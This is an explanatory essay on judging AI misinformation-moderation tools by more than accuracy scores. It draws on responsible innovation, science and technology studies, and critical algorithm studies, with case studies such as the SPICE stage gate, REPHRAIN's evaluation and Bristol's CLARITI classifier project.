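# Responsible innovation, science and technology studies and critical algorithm studies as ways of evaluating AI tools against misinformation

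## What are AI tools against misinformation, and why judge them by more than accuracy?

Automated moderation tools are programs that select, label, demote or remove posts on social media, or help people do so. Many of them deal with misinformation, which is false or misleading content presented as fact, whatever the intent of the person sharing it. Someone who shares a bogus cancer cure in good faith is still spreading misinformation. Platforms such as Facebook and X use these tools, as do fact-checkers, the people and organisations that publish verdicts on whether public claims are true. The volume of material makes it hard to do without them. On a typical weekday, software from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact processes about a third of a million sentences from news sites, broadcasts, podcasts and social media. More than 40 fact-checking organisations in 30 countries use it.

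Engineers mostly judge AI tools against misinformation by how often the tools' verdicts match those of humans. Scholars in responsible research and innovation, science and technology studies, and critical algorithm studies consider that test too narrow.

### The path of one post

Suppose somebody writes, "New study PROVES the flu jab gives one in ten people the flu. Why is nobody talking about this?" Suppose also that the study exists but found only that one person in ten had a sore arm or a mild temperature for a day.

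*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest for fact-checking software, with tasks that follow the order in which journalists work. A fact-checker decides whether a claim is worth checking, looks for earlier fact-checks of it, gathers evidence, reaches a verdict and writes it up. If the claim was posted on a platform, the platform then decides what to do with the post.

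Two kinds of software are used for this work. A classifier is a model that assigns an item to one of a set of categories, such as "factual" or "misinformation", and learns to do so from examples that people have labelled. Full Fact's topic classifier, for instance, learned from 10,000 news articles, each with one or more of 17 topic labels (*How AI can help fact checkers*, 2025). Generative large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and X's assistant Grok, write text in response to an instruction and can often do a new task with few or no labelled examples. The distinction isn't sharp, because many classifiers are small language models that engineers have retrained for one task.

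Classifiers still do much of the work of choosing claims to check. Full Fact further trained BERT, a language model from Google, on its own labelled sentences to recognise claims about quantities, claims about cause and effect, and predictions. The software drops predictions, which nobody can verify yet, and this sorting cuts hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands. It would keep the flu post as a claim about cause and effect. By February 2025 Full Fact had also begun trying LLMs for this step, mainly to find health claims in long videos. Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) combine the two methods in *ContextClaim*, where an LLM summarises Wikipedia material about the people and things a claim mentions, and a classifier receives the summary along with the claim.

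The next step is matching, which checks whether a fact-checker has already dealt with a claim, as one may have done with the flu story last winter. Full Fact's older matching tool turned each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings pointed in similar directions. The tool often mixed up different people or places, so the team added a component that recognises names and trained a neural network to estimate how likely a match was. More recently, it added a generative model, which needs far fewer examples and so adapts more easily to other languages. Research teams have been slower to change. In *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025), a contest in matching claims to fact-checks across languages, the most common way to improve a system was still to retrain the models that produce the vectors, and many teams added a second stage to re-rank the candidates.

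If no earlier fact-check turns up, a person or a program has to judge the claim from scratch. The flu post mentions a study without linking to it, so the software must first find the paper, which is one of the tasks in the 2026 CheckThat! contest. It then compares the claim with the evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard research design, in which a model sorts the claim into "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information". Retrained classifiers did this for years, and researchers now test LLMs on it as well. Full Fact wrote in February 2025 that it never asks a model whether a claim is true, because no model could answer reliably. Users of X, however, routinely type "@grok is this true?" under a post. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests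 to Grok and a rival assistant, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

The platform then chooses whether to act. According to Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2022), in *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems*, Facebook at the time put warnings on posts that outside fact-checkers had rated false, showed those posts to fewer people, and removed misinformation that might contribute to imminent harm. Its parent company, Meta, has since ended that fact-checking programme in the United States. X relies on Community Notes, in which users write and rate notes on posts, and a note appears when raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that their own AI writer produced 52% of the notes X displayed in June 2026. A small trained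 network picks the posts most likely to earn a note, LLMs research and write the text, and users' ratings still determine which notes appear.

Meta is going further with moderation in general, including advertisements. It plans to have LLMs do more than 90% of the review work for some kinds of content by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). Meta (2026) says people will still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts.

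### How engineers score the tools

The scoring starts from ground truth, the set of human-labelled examples that developers use to train and test a model. One example would be the flu post with a fact-checker's label "misinformation" attached. Usmanova and colleagues use a common split of 80% of the examples for training, 10% for adjusting the model during training, and 10% for a final test on unseen examples. The score measures how often the model reproduces the human label. Researchers can score LLMs in the same way without first training them on the labelled examples. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 LLMs predicted the ratings that PolitiFact, an American fact-checker, had given to more than 6,000 claims, on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

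Suppose fact-checkers have labelled 100 posts in a test set of 1,000 as misinformation. A tool flags 80 posts, including 60 of those 100.

| Term | Meaning | In this test |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | A legitimate item that the tool flags as misinformation | A mother's accurate post about her son's temperature after a flu jab; 20 such errors |
| False negative | A false item that the tool misses | The flu post itself, if it slips through; 40 such errors |
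| Precision | The share of flagged items that the tool flags rightly | 60 of 80, or 0.75 |
| Recall | The share of target items that the tool finds | 60 of 100, or 0.60 |
| F1 | The harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.67 |

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a tool can't score well by excelling at one and neglecting the other. A tool that correctly flagged only one post would have perfect precision, a recall of 0.01 and an F1 of about 0.02.

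Plain accuracy, the share of all items that the model labels as the humans did, is easier to understand but also easier to misuse. The tool in the table labels 940 of 1,000 posts correctly, or 94%, but a program that never flags anything would get 90%. Researchers therefore often report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, which gives rare and common categories equal weight. The tool has a macro F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the program that flags nothing. Usmanova and colleagues warn that accuracy and macro F1 can differ by up to 20 points for the same model when one label dominates.

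Developers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If they set the tool to flag posts on weaker suspicion, recall goes up and precision tends to fall. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that false negatives let harm spread, while false positives erode users' trust. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight by convention, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer that weighting for vaccines, elections or any other subject.

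### What a good score leaves open

Accuracy scores are still useful because they are easy to produce and repeat, and they reveal tools that do not work. But anyone who relies on a score also accepts the many assumptions behind it.

The first problem with accuracy is the labels it is measured against. In a study that Wack and Warren cite, three hired professional fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time on the 188 posts they rated, and Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time. Some of the "errors" a model makes against labels like these are disagreements that the professionals have among themselves.

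Someone also chose the categories used to label posts. Xiong and colleagues collect conflicting definitions of misinformation and related terms. Some authors reserve "misinformation" for falsehoods that people share without meaning harm, while others include anything false or misleading. One definition of "fake news" requires an intention to deceive, while another includes satire. The flu post is hard to classify under any scheme because it distorts a real finding, so it could be called false, misleading or short of context. If a test set has only two categories, whoever labels the post has to pick one, and the score then measures whether the model picked the same one.

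A more fundamental question is which problem a tool should address. Most tools exist to stop people believing falsehoods. Wack and Warren looked at posts that users of X had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of them and judged 51.4% of those to be true. This is only a rough measure of how often people doubt accurate posts, because Grok can be wrong and some of the askers were only mocking the poster. Still, if anything like half of what people doubt is accurate, misplaced doubt is a sizeable problem, and a tool that can only flag falsehoods does nothing about it, however high its F1 score.

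An overall score also doesn't show who bears the errors. Neumann and colleagues distinguish between people who post a claim, people it describes, people who need good information on the subject, people who supply evidence about it, and users who report posts to professional fact-checkers. Two tools with identical scores can treat these groups very differently. They cite research in the related field of hate-speech detection, which found that software wrongly labelled tweets in African American English as toxic disproportionately often.

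*Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) relays Meta employees' complaints to the Guardian that the company's AI moderation misses nuance, particularly outside English, takes down posts that it should leave alone, and makes it harder for users to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be correct, because an average over all posts can hide a poor record in one language, and an error rate doesn't measure how hard it is to appeal.

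Computer scientists also criticise test scores, but usually because a system that scores well on one dataset can do badly on another. Usmanova and colleagues found that the best system on one set of scientific claims, with a macro F1 of 0.70, scored only 0.31 on a set of climate claims from social media. The natural remedy is to test on more and better data, but even a tool that did equally well on every dataset would have labels, categories and a purpose that somebody chose. The three frameworks start with those choices.

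### Three frameworks for a wider evaluation

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) comes from research policy. The term became common around 2010 in the European Union's funding programmes, after earlier work on the ethical, legal and social aspects of science that the Human Genome Project had prompted. Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, made RRI a main theme, and the current programme keeps many of its elements but not as a separate theme. RRI asks innovators to anticipate effects, examine their own assumptions, include others and change course. In practice, a social scientist may join a laboratory and question engineers about their choices while they can still change them, or a project may hold workshops with the people whom a product will affect. An RRI practitioner assessing a plan for a tool to catch posts like the one about the flu jab would ask what the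 platform hopes to gain from it, and what the builders would do if nurses or parents said they did not want it.

Science and technology studies (STS) is the older field, and it began as a way of studying science rather than of improving it. From the 1970s sociologists set out to explain accepted scientific beliefs by the same kinds of causes as rejected ones, a rule they called symmetry, and some spent long periods in laboratories watching how instrument readings turned into published facts. Observation, interviews and historical case studies remain the usual methods. An STS researcher would follow the label "misinformation" back to its origin: who applied it, on whose authority, and what they had to ignore to make an untidy post fit the box. (To ask how a verdict gained its authority is not yet to say that the verdict is wrong, a point on which critics and defenders of STS have argued for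 decades.)

Critical algorithm studies emerged in the 2010s, when sociologists, media scholars and lawyers began studying search engines, credit scores and news feeds. Some researchers run audits by giving a system matched inputs and comparing the results. Others interview the workers who label data, or read what companies publish about their products. Their typical concern is power, so they ask who benefits from the way a system sorts people and posts, and who can contest the result.

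The three approaches overlap heavily, and the same scholar may publish under more than one of these labels. RRI took from STS the habit of placing social scientists in laboratories and the conviction that technical choices contain social ones. Much of critical algorithm studies is STS applied to software, with a stronger interest in inequality. The approaches differ over what should follow from the research. STS's symmetry rule, strictly applied, yields no advice. RRI practitioners address builders and funders and hope to persuade them. Many scholars of algorithms are less hopeful, since the company that profits from a system usually also decides whether to change it.

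### Expertise and legitimacy

All three raise the question of who should judge, where expertise is easily confused with legitimacy. Expertise is competence in a subject, while legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind others. An immunologist can say with authority that an injected flu vaccine, which contains no live virus, cannot give anyone the flu, but that knowledge does not entitle her to take down a stranger's post. A parliament may well have the right to make rules about what platforms remove, even though few of its members could explain how a vaccine works. Test scores measure agreement with people whom the developers consider competent, so they are evidence of expertise at most. Even if a tool agreed with immunologists on every post, someone would still have to decide whether the platform should act on its output, and under whose rules.

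Legitimacy has two senses. In the normative sense, a body is legitimate if it actually has the right to decide, which people have to settle by argument about, for example, consent, fair procedure and accountability. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that the body has that right, and a survey can measure it. People may widely distrust a fair process or approve of an unfair one. Neumann and colleagues recount how Facebook faced complaints, mostly from conservatives, that its misinformation labels were politically biased. It then reportedly relaxed some of its standards so that content it would once have flagged stayed up without a label. That may have raised the company's standing with the people who complained, but their approval could not show that the old labels had been biased, or that Facebook had the right to apply them. Neumann and colleagues worry that some readers might now get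 less reliable labelling than others.

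## What does responsible research and innovation ask of such a tool?

Facebook relaxed its labelling standards after the labels had appeared on people's posts and drawn complaints. RRI is an attempt to have that kind of argument earlier, while builders can still change a design easily.

The drawback of arguing early is that nobody knows yet what the technology will do. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, called this the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, its makers can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, companies, customers and laws have come to depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

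The dilemma applies to moderation software even though a platform can switch off a model in minutes, because people and other systems come to depend on the model. The ranking system relies on its output, and fact-checkers start writing verdicts in the format that the software reads best. The company also lets go of the moderators who used to do the job, so a year later nobody is left to do the work by hand if the platform switches the model off.

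RRI's proponents want builders to think through more of the possible outcomes at the start and to remain able to change course later. They don't claim that this lets anyone predict the future.

### Definitions and motives

Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe (2012) write in *Responsible Research and Innovation* that responsible research and innovation (RRI) became prominent in European policy in May 2011, with workshops in Brussels and London. At the London workshop, René von Schomberg, a philosopher at the European Commission, circulated a working definition. He described RRI as an open, interactive process in which innovators and other members of society respond to one another, so that both the innovation process and the products it brings to market are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. He based his account of what is desirable on goals already in the EU treaties, such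 as economic growth, jobs, competitiveness and environmental quality. Owen and colleagues point out that these goals can conflict, and ask which should come first.

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, defined responsible innovation more briefly as caring for the future by jointly looking after science and innovation in the present. Their framework does not list approved goals. People have to work those out as a project goes along, and the framework is mostly about how to do that. This suits a tool that demotes posts, because European law protects both free expression and public health, but neither commitment settles how many harmless posts a platform may bury to slow one harmful rumour.

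People also disagreed from the start about why to do RRI. Octavi Quintana, the Commission official who opened the Brussels workshop, wanted to involve civil society very early "to avoid misunderstanding and difficulties afterwards". That reason is instrumental, because consultation then serves a goal already fixed. Owen and colleagues argue for RRI for reasons they call normative (people have a right to a say in changes that affect them) and substantive (decisions improve when they draw on more kinds of knowledge). A platform could run identical workshops for any of these reasons. One way to tell the reasons apart is to ask whether anything the participants said could have led the platform to drop the tool.

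### The public's questions

Many of the framework's questions came from members of the public. *The Future of Science Governance* (Chilvers and Macnaghten, 2011) reviewed 17 public dialogues that the British government programme Sciencewise had sponsored since 2005, on subjects such as stem cells, forensic DNA and geoengineering. In a typical dialogue, moderators led discussions in small groups of people who had no prior connection to the subject and were given briefing material and access to expert opinion.

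Participants were mostly enthusiastic about science, and their doubts were about who was doing it and why. In the dialogue on synthetic biology, they wanted to know what researchers stood to gain, what other effects the work might have, and how the researchers knew they were right. Across the dialogues, people also doubted that government would act in the public interest and felt excluded from funding decisions. They worried that technology was developing faster than regulation, and wondered whether scientific culture discouraged researchers from voicing concerns.

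Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten sorted such questions into three groups: product, process and purpose. Product questions concern results: who benefits, who bears the risks, what else might happen, and what nobody can know in advance. An F1 score gives part of the answer to one of these. Process questions concern how people do the work, including who sets the standards, who is in control and who takes responsibility if things go wrong. Purpose questions concern motives and alternatives, including why anyone should do the work at all, who gains, and what else might work.

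Institutions also find some of these questions easier than others. Chilvers and Macnaghten concluded that science and policy bodies had at least partly responded to the complaint about exclusion, but much less to doubts about purpose and pace. The dialogues are imperfect evidence here because none of them dealt with content moderation, and Chilvers and Macnaghten cite the criticism that small moderated groups tend to lose minority views. Still, most people would want to ask "how do you know you are right?" of a company that had just demoted their post.

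### Four dimensions

Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, wanted innovation to be anticipatory, reflective, deliberative and responsive. In a journal article the same year, Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten called these four dimensions anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness, and matched each to methods, most of which already existed.

Anticipation means systematically asking "what if?" about side effects as well as intended effects. Unlike forecasting, it doesn't require anyone to say which outcome is most likely. Its methods include horizon scanning (a regular search for early signs of change), scenario writing, and vision assessment, which examines the promises that a technology's promoters make. *The EPSRC AREA framework, explained for researchers*, a guide from the British training provider ORBIT, adds misuse-case analysis, in which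 a team works out how somebody could abuse its product. If a tool demotes posts that resemble a debunked claim, for example, a campaigner could invent a falsehood that closely resembles an opponent's true claim, wait for a fact-checker to debunk it, and let the software demote both.

Reflexivity is hard to practise alone because it concerns assumptions that builders don't notice they are making. Genus and Iskandarova (2017), in *Responsible innovation*, summarise it as awareness of one's own commitments, of the limits of one's knowledge, and of the possibility that other people would frame the problem differently. Methods include codes of conduct and training across disciplines. Midstream modulation is more demanding. A social scientist in the laboratory meets an engineer regularly and asks what decision they are facing, what considerations bear on it, what the alternatives are and what would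 follow from each. The CLARITI collaboration brought sociologists into a team building a misinformation classifier in a similar spirit.

Inclusion extends the discussion beyond the experts and organisations that normally take part. Citizens' juries, consensus conferences, focus groups and lay seats on expert committees all do this, but they give participants very different amounts of power. ORBIT distinguishes consulting people, involving them, collaborating with them and empowering them. A platform that emails its users a survey about "trust and safety" is only consulting them. The Alzheimer's Society in Britain goes much further. According to Owen and colleagues, it has a network of some 200 carers and people with dementia who help to set research priorities and sit on the panels that award grants.

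Responsiveness is the capacity to change shape or direction as people's views become known and circumstances change. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten list regulation, standards, moratoriums, stage gates (reviews a project must pass before its next phase) and value-sensitive design, which turns values such as privacy into engineering requirements, as ways to achieve it. Without responsiveness, nobody has to act on the information and arguments that the other three dimensions produce.

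Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) condensed all this into four verbs: anticipate, reflect, engage and act. In guidance last updated in January 2026, EPSRC asks the researchers it funds to explore possible impacts without trying to predict them, to reflect on their purposes and motives, to open these up to wider debate, and to let the results influence the direction of the research. ORBIT's trainers apply each verb to the process, product, purpose and people of a project, which gives 16 combinations. They warn that without "act" the other three become "an audit trail rather than a working method".

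EPSRC's guidance is mild. The council says it doesn't wish to be prescriptive, and allows that detailed consideration may sometimes be premature or even unwarranted. Its parent body addresses companies as well: UKRI's *Responsible innovation*, updated in July 2026, tells businesses to consider the effects of a new product on customers, suppliers, investors and wider society, and points them to a guidance standard called PAS 440. (The European Commission's own programmes organised RRI differently, around what ORBIT's *The Six Keys of RRI* calls keys. They are policy themes such as gender equality and open access, and they help less with judging a particular design.)

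These documents set out what to ask about a moderation tool, but none contains a threshold for how bad an answer has to be before the launch should stop. There is also little research to consult. Genus and Iskandarova found 269 publications up to 2015 with "responsible innovation" in the title, of which only 61 reported original data. In one of the few early cases where somebody did set conditions, they held back an experiment involving a balloon and a hose because it had not met them.

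### SPICE and the stage gate

SPICE, short for Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering, was a British project that ran from 2010 to 2013, funded by EPSRC and two other research councils. Its scientists wanted to know whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, as particles from large volcanic eruptions do. Most of the work took place in laboratories and on computers, but the team also planned one outdoor test of a possible way to deliver the particles. They would pump water, about 150 litres according to Scientific American's *Canceled*, up a one-kilometre hose attached to a balloon.

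The test was a trivial environmental hazard, but it mattered as a precedent. Slides about the project on the US National Academies website describe it both as a balloon spraying water over Cambridgeshire and as the UK's first field trial of climate-engineering technology. A conventional risk assessment covers only the physical hazards of the balloon.

EPSRC therefore made the test conditional on a stage-gate review. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten set out its five criteria:

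- The test is safe, and the team has identified and managed the main risks.
- It complies with the relevant regulations.
- The team will explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly to everyone concerned.
- The team has described possible future uses and their effects, and has a way of reviewing these as new information comes in.
- The team has a way of finding out what the public and other interested parties think about those uses and effects.

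The panel that judged the evidence consisted of an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and someone from civil society. The experiment was benign, and in June 2011 the panel accepted the team's case on safety and regulation, the tests that engineers usually face. But it asked for more work on communication, future uses and public views.

The SPICE researchers had meanwhile announced in mid-September that the equipment tests would begin in October. On 29 September EPSRC postponed them to allow more engagement with stakeholders, as Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring* reported. Matthew Watson, the earth scientist who led SPICE, wrote in *Testbed delay* (2011), on his blog The Reluctant Geoengineer, that the team supported the postponement and that he wasn't "gutted", although journalists had rung expecting him to be.

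Macnaghten, who had chaired the panel, and Owen drew lessons in Nature that November. They had tried hard to intervene early, but in passages that The Reluctant Geoengineer (2011) quotes, they conceded that the review framework should have existed before the project did, that nobody should have announced a test date until the team had met the criteria, and that the money and staff for social research should have come earlier.

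The project partners jointly called off the balloon test in May 2012, and accounts of the reason differ. In *Testbed news* (2012), on The Reluctant Geoengineer, Watson gave his own view that no international agreements governed such work. He also described a patent application covering some of the technology, filed by a consultant who had taken part in an early workshop. The team learned the details only a year into the project. Climate Central's *Geoengineering Faces Dilemma* (2012) treats the potential patent dispute as the main reason. Physics World reported an explanation from the team that EPSRC had not opened the gate, so the researchers couldn't spend its money on the trial. One expert whose comments the Science Media Centre passed to journalists thought the unopened gate was reason enough to postpone.

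The partners made the final decision to cancel the experiment, partly over a conflict of interest that wasn't among the five criteria. The panel never said no, so it would be too strong to say that RRI stopped the experiment. But without the gate, the balloon would presumably have gone up in October 2011, before anyone had dealt with the patent or consulted the public. The review could delay the launch because EPSRC controlled the money and had made some of it conditional on the answers. The laboratory work and the simulations continued, so the review held up the launch without shutting down the research.

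### Criteria for software: the REPHRAIN evaluation

A language model has little in common with a hose, so a platform would need criteria written for software. The nearest published example comes from child protection. The British government's Safety Tech Challenge Fund paid five teams to build prototypes that would detect or block child sexual abuse material on services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and the receiver can read a message. REPHRAIN, a national research centre on privacy and online harm, was the outside evaluator. In its announcement, *Safety Tech Challenge Fund*, the centre says that, to its knowledge, this was the first independent public evaluation of automated industry tools for protecting children online.

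Peersman, May-Chahal and colleagues list nine criteria in *Towards a Framework for Evaluating CSAM Prevention & Detection Tools*. One is performance, together with robustness and scalability. The others are human-centredness, human rights impact, security, transparency, accountability (including users' ability to dispute a decision), fairness, use of current research, and ease of maintenance.

The questions under each heading are concrete, and many would suit a misinformation tool with little change. The evaluators ask whether less intrusive means could achieve the same aim, whether users had a meaningful part in the design, and whether people can challenge a decision in time for it to matter. Under performance, they ask how realistic the test data is, how the tool copes with users who try to evade it, and whether the developers measure blocking and reporting separately. The last question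 matters because an error rate that is tolerable when a human reviews the result may be too high when the software acts by itself.

The evaluators published draft criteria on 24 March 2022, took comments for about two weeks from industry, academics, police and charities, and issued the final version in July. By then the government had already chosen the five projects and the developers had been at work for months. Macnaghten and Owen had regretted the same mistake in SPICE. The evaluators then reviewed the available information on each prototype and recorded which safeguards were present and which were missing. They stated that they were neither endorsing nor rejecting any tool.

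Two outside readers thought a verdict was due. *A well-executed exercise in snake oil evaluation* (2023), a post on Bentham's Gaze, a blog by information-security researchers, praises the evaluation but calls the challenge itself intellectually dishonest, arguing that end-to-end encryption means only the sender and receiver can learn anything about a message. The Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024) recommends REPHRAIN's framework for assessing such technologies and concludes that client-side scanning, in which software checks content on the user's own device, should be rejected outright.

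REPHRAIN's restraint is defensible, since its job was to inform a public debate and the prototypes were unfinished. But it had no gate like SPICE's, so the criteria showed readers what each tool lacked without any automatic consequence. REPHRAIN was also largely unable to address the questions about purpose, because the government had settled the purpose when it set up the fund.

### A worked example: matching posts to fact-checks

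Suppose a platform wants to use a language model that compares each new post with a library of published fact-checks. When the model matches a post to a claim that a fact-checker has rated false, the ranking system shows the post to fewer people. The post about the flu jab would match last winter's fact-check, and the platform would reduce its reach without saying so.

A benchmark report on the model would list the test set, the languages and the number of posts. It would give precision, recall, F1 and how often the right fact-check came first or in the first ten results, with the same figures for rival models. It might also include speed and cost. These results are useful, and a model that can't find the right fact-check needs no further review.

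Finding a relevant fact-check is a different task from finding a post that deserves demotion. Last winter's fact-check is relevant to a post that says "No, the flu jab does NOT give one in ten people the flu", and to a nurse's post that quotes the rumour in order to correct it. Both matches can count as successes on a matching benchmark. But if the platform penalises every matched post, they become false positives that penalise people for correcting misinformation.

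An RRI review would combine a gate like EPSRC's with questions like REPHRAIN's. The table gives one version with invented numerical limits; a real panel would have to choose its own.

| Dimension | Questions | Evidence to collect | Whom to ask | Result that stops or changes the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Which harmless posts will the model match? Who might game it? What happens if the platform does nothing? | Scenarios; a misuse exercise; a silent trial in which the model makes matches but leaves every post's reach alone | Fact-checkers, appeals staff, health workers, speakers of each language | More than 5% of matches in any language are posts that don't make the false claim: no launch in that language |
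| Reflexivity | Why lower a post's reach instead of showing the fact-check beside it? What does the company gain? | A dated record of the options considered; expected savings; declarations of financial interest | Engineers, product managers and executives, with an outsider asking | Nobody has compared demotion with a visible label: run that comparison first |
| Inclusion | Who will bear the errors? Do fact-checkers accept this use of their verdicts? | Citizens' panels that discuss real matches; interviews with people whose posts the silent trial matched wrongly | Users who post about health, people whom the claims describe, the fact-checkers | Participants accept demotion for dangerous medical claims but not for political ones: narrow the tool to medical claims |
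| Responsiveness | Who can pause the tool, and how fast? How does a user learn of a demotion and contest it? | A drill: withdraw one fact-check and time how long every affected post takes to regain its reach; records of trial appeals | Engineers on call, the review panel, users who appealed | The drill takes more than an hour, or only the product team can pause the tool: no launch |

The silent trial shows most clearly how the two kinds of evaluation can lead to different conclusions. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 posts that the model would have demoted, 1,800 in English and 200 in Spanish, and find 36 mistakes in English and 24 in Spanish. Overall precision is 97%, and a benchmark report might well lead with that figure. But the error rate is 2% in English and 12% in Spanish. The Spanish figure is rough because it comes from only 200 posts, but the true rate very probably lies between 8%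 and 17%, well over the limit. The tool can therefore go on to a small live trial in English, but not yet in Spanish.

The panel must set the 5% limit before anyone sees these results. If it waits, the product team will have a launch date and a strong reason to accept 12% for now, much as the SPICE researchers had a month in mind for their balloon test before it had passed the stage-gate review.

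The drill in the bottom row deals with a failure that the model's error rate and F1 score don't measure. If one fact-check matches 40,000 posts and the fact-checker later withdraws it, the platform has wrongly demoted all 40,000, even if the model made every match correctly. The harm depends on how quickly the correction reaches those posts. The declarations of interest come from SPICE, where a patent surfaced after a year. Here the equivalent conflict might be a supplier who sells the platform both the model and the fact-checks.

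The obvious objection is that all this takes time. Postponing a balloon flight by six months hurt nobody, at least in the short run, but false claims about vaccines keep circulating while a citizens' panel meets. A fair review must also count the harm of waiting, so the anticipation questions include what happens if the platform does nothing. In an outbreak, the panel might reasonably approve a narrow launch at once, limited to a handful of dangerous medical claims in the languages that passed. The tool would then stop on a set date unless the panel renewed it.

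RRI also can't supply the 5% figure, because choosing it means judging whose losses matter more. Free-speech lawyers might want 1%, while doctors in the middle of a measles outbreak might accept 10%. Unlike a benchmark, the framework gives them a procedure for arguing about the number openly before launch.

Finally, someone has to decide whether a project passes the gate. EPSRC didn't build the balloon, and it could withhold the money. A platform that writes its own criteria, appoints its own panel and can overrule that panel is much less able to stop itself. It could partly bind itself by publishing the criteria and the panel's findings before launch, and by letting the panel, rather than the product team, decide whether to switch the tool on.

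## What did sociologists find when they joined a team building a misinformation classifier?

The matching tool and its review panel are imaginary, but sociologists have asked the builders of a real classifier many of the same questions. In CLARITI, a project at the University of Bristol, two social scientists met regularly for about eight months with two data scientists who were building a model to detect misinformation on Twitter, now X. At every step, the group found what it called algorithmic contingencies, points where another reasonable choice would have led to different results. EPSRC had withheld money from the balloon project until the answers were good enough, but nobody could do that here, and the data scientists published their main results before the group had finished its critique.

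### How the four worked together

Richard Owen, who had helped write the framework with the four dimensions, and Andrés Domínguez Hernández led the responsible-innovation programme at REPHRAIN, the centre that evaluated the child-protection prototypes. REPHRAIN also supported the classifier. After the technical project had won its funding, they invited the classifier's builders, Dan Saattrup Nielsen and Ryan McConville, to join a voluntary collaboration. *Ethical, political and epistemic implications of machine learning (mis)information classification* (Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues, 2023) reports what the group found, and *‘We have opened a can of worms’* (Domínguez Hernández and Owen, 2024) explains how the group worked.

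The Bristol group used collaborative ethnography, in which the people being observed help to interpret and write up what happens. Ethnographers usually do this themselves. The social scientists began by asking the data scientists what they counted as misinformation and as true. The data scientists explained their work, and the group drew mind maps and then a diagram of how the model was built. The social scientists drafted the interpretation, and the data scientists corrected and expanded it.

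Outside critics often get the technology wrong, and this collaboration guards against that. It also means that Nielsen and McConville were judging their own classifier, and Domínguez Hernández and Owen were judging their own method. The group worked on anticipation, reflexivity and responsiveness but largely left out inclusion. Neither paper describes a meeting with users, moderators or fact-checkers.

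### Why a classifier needs somebody's verdicts

The group borrowed the term "ground-truthing" from the sociologist Florian Jaton, who spent 30 months embedded with AI teams (*Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, Issues in Science and Technology). In *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism* (2021), Jaton uses the term for everything people do to establish that a program's answers are correct, including labelling examples, deciding what problem the program should solve and deciding which data to collect.

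Jaton concludes that a bias-free learning algorithm is a contradiction in terms, and that people should ask which biases a system has and how they got there. Bias here means an assumption that the program's examples can't supply, rather than prejudice, as in everyday speech. Jaton draws on the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who argued in 1980 that a learning program without any bias could only look up the examples it had already stored. To classify a new post about flu jabs, a program has to treat some resemblance to the old posts as important, such as wording, subject or author, and somebody has to bring in an assumption about which resemblance matters because the old posts can't settle it.

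Domínguez Hernández and colleagues likewise say that trusting scientists over anonymous accounts is a bias, but a socially acceptable one that may well work. Their aim was to get the model's builders to notice their choices and write them down, not to remove bias from the model or find a better way of locating the truth.

Jaton goes further and makes hesitation the measure of a project's morality. He borrows the idea of a "genuine option" from the philosopher William James, meaning a choice that people must make on the spot and that leads to one future rather than another. In this sense, a project is more moral the more its makers stop at such choices, investigate them and leave a record. Jaton proposes a chart that would count the recorded hesitations over problem, data and labels, with a larger shape meaning more morality. He calls this speculative and says the chart would be worthless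 without the reports behind it. But a team could record dozens of hesitations and still choose badly every time, so the chart would measure how well the team kept records. His three headings are more useful. They correspond closely to the first three of the five steps that the Bristol group examined, which were defining the problem, choosing inputs and outputs, establishing the ground truth, validating the model and deploying it.

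### Defining the problem

Like most researchers in the field, the data scientists treated misinformation detection as a classification task, here with two categories, "factual" and "misinformation". This left open what information the model should use. Some earlier systems had searched the wording of political statements and news for signs of intent to deceive. In *MuMiN*, a paper on the dataset they built, Nielsen and McConville (2022) argue that a claim's wording is too closely tied to one event, so a model that must handle new events also needs the claim's context, such as who shares it and how others respond.

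Six working hypotheses, drawn from earlier studies, plausible assumptions and experiments, guided the project:

- People reply to and retweet posts about misinformation differently from posts about true claims.
- Posts about misinformation use different images.
- The users who discuss misinformation are different, judging by their followers, the accounts they follow and what they post.
- Misinformation spreads faster than true claims.
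- Posts about misinformation use different hashtags.
- A classifier trained on one language or one subject won't work on new languages and events.

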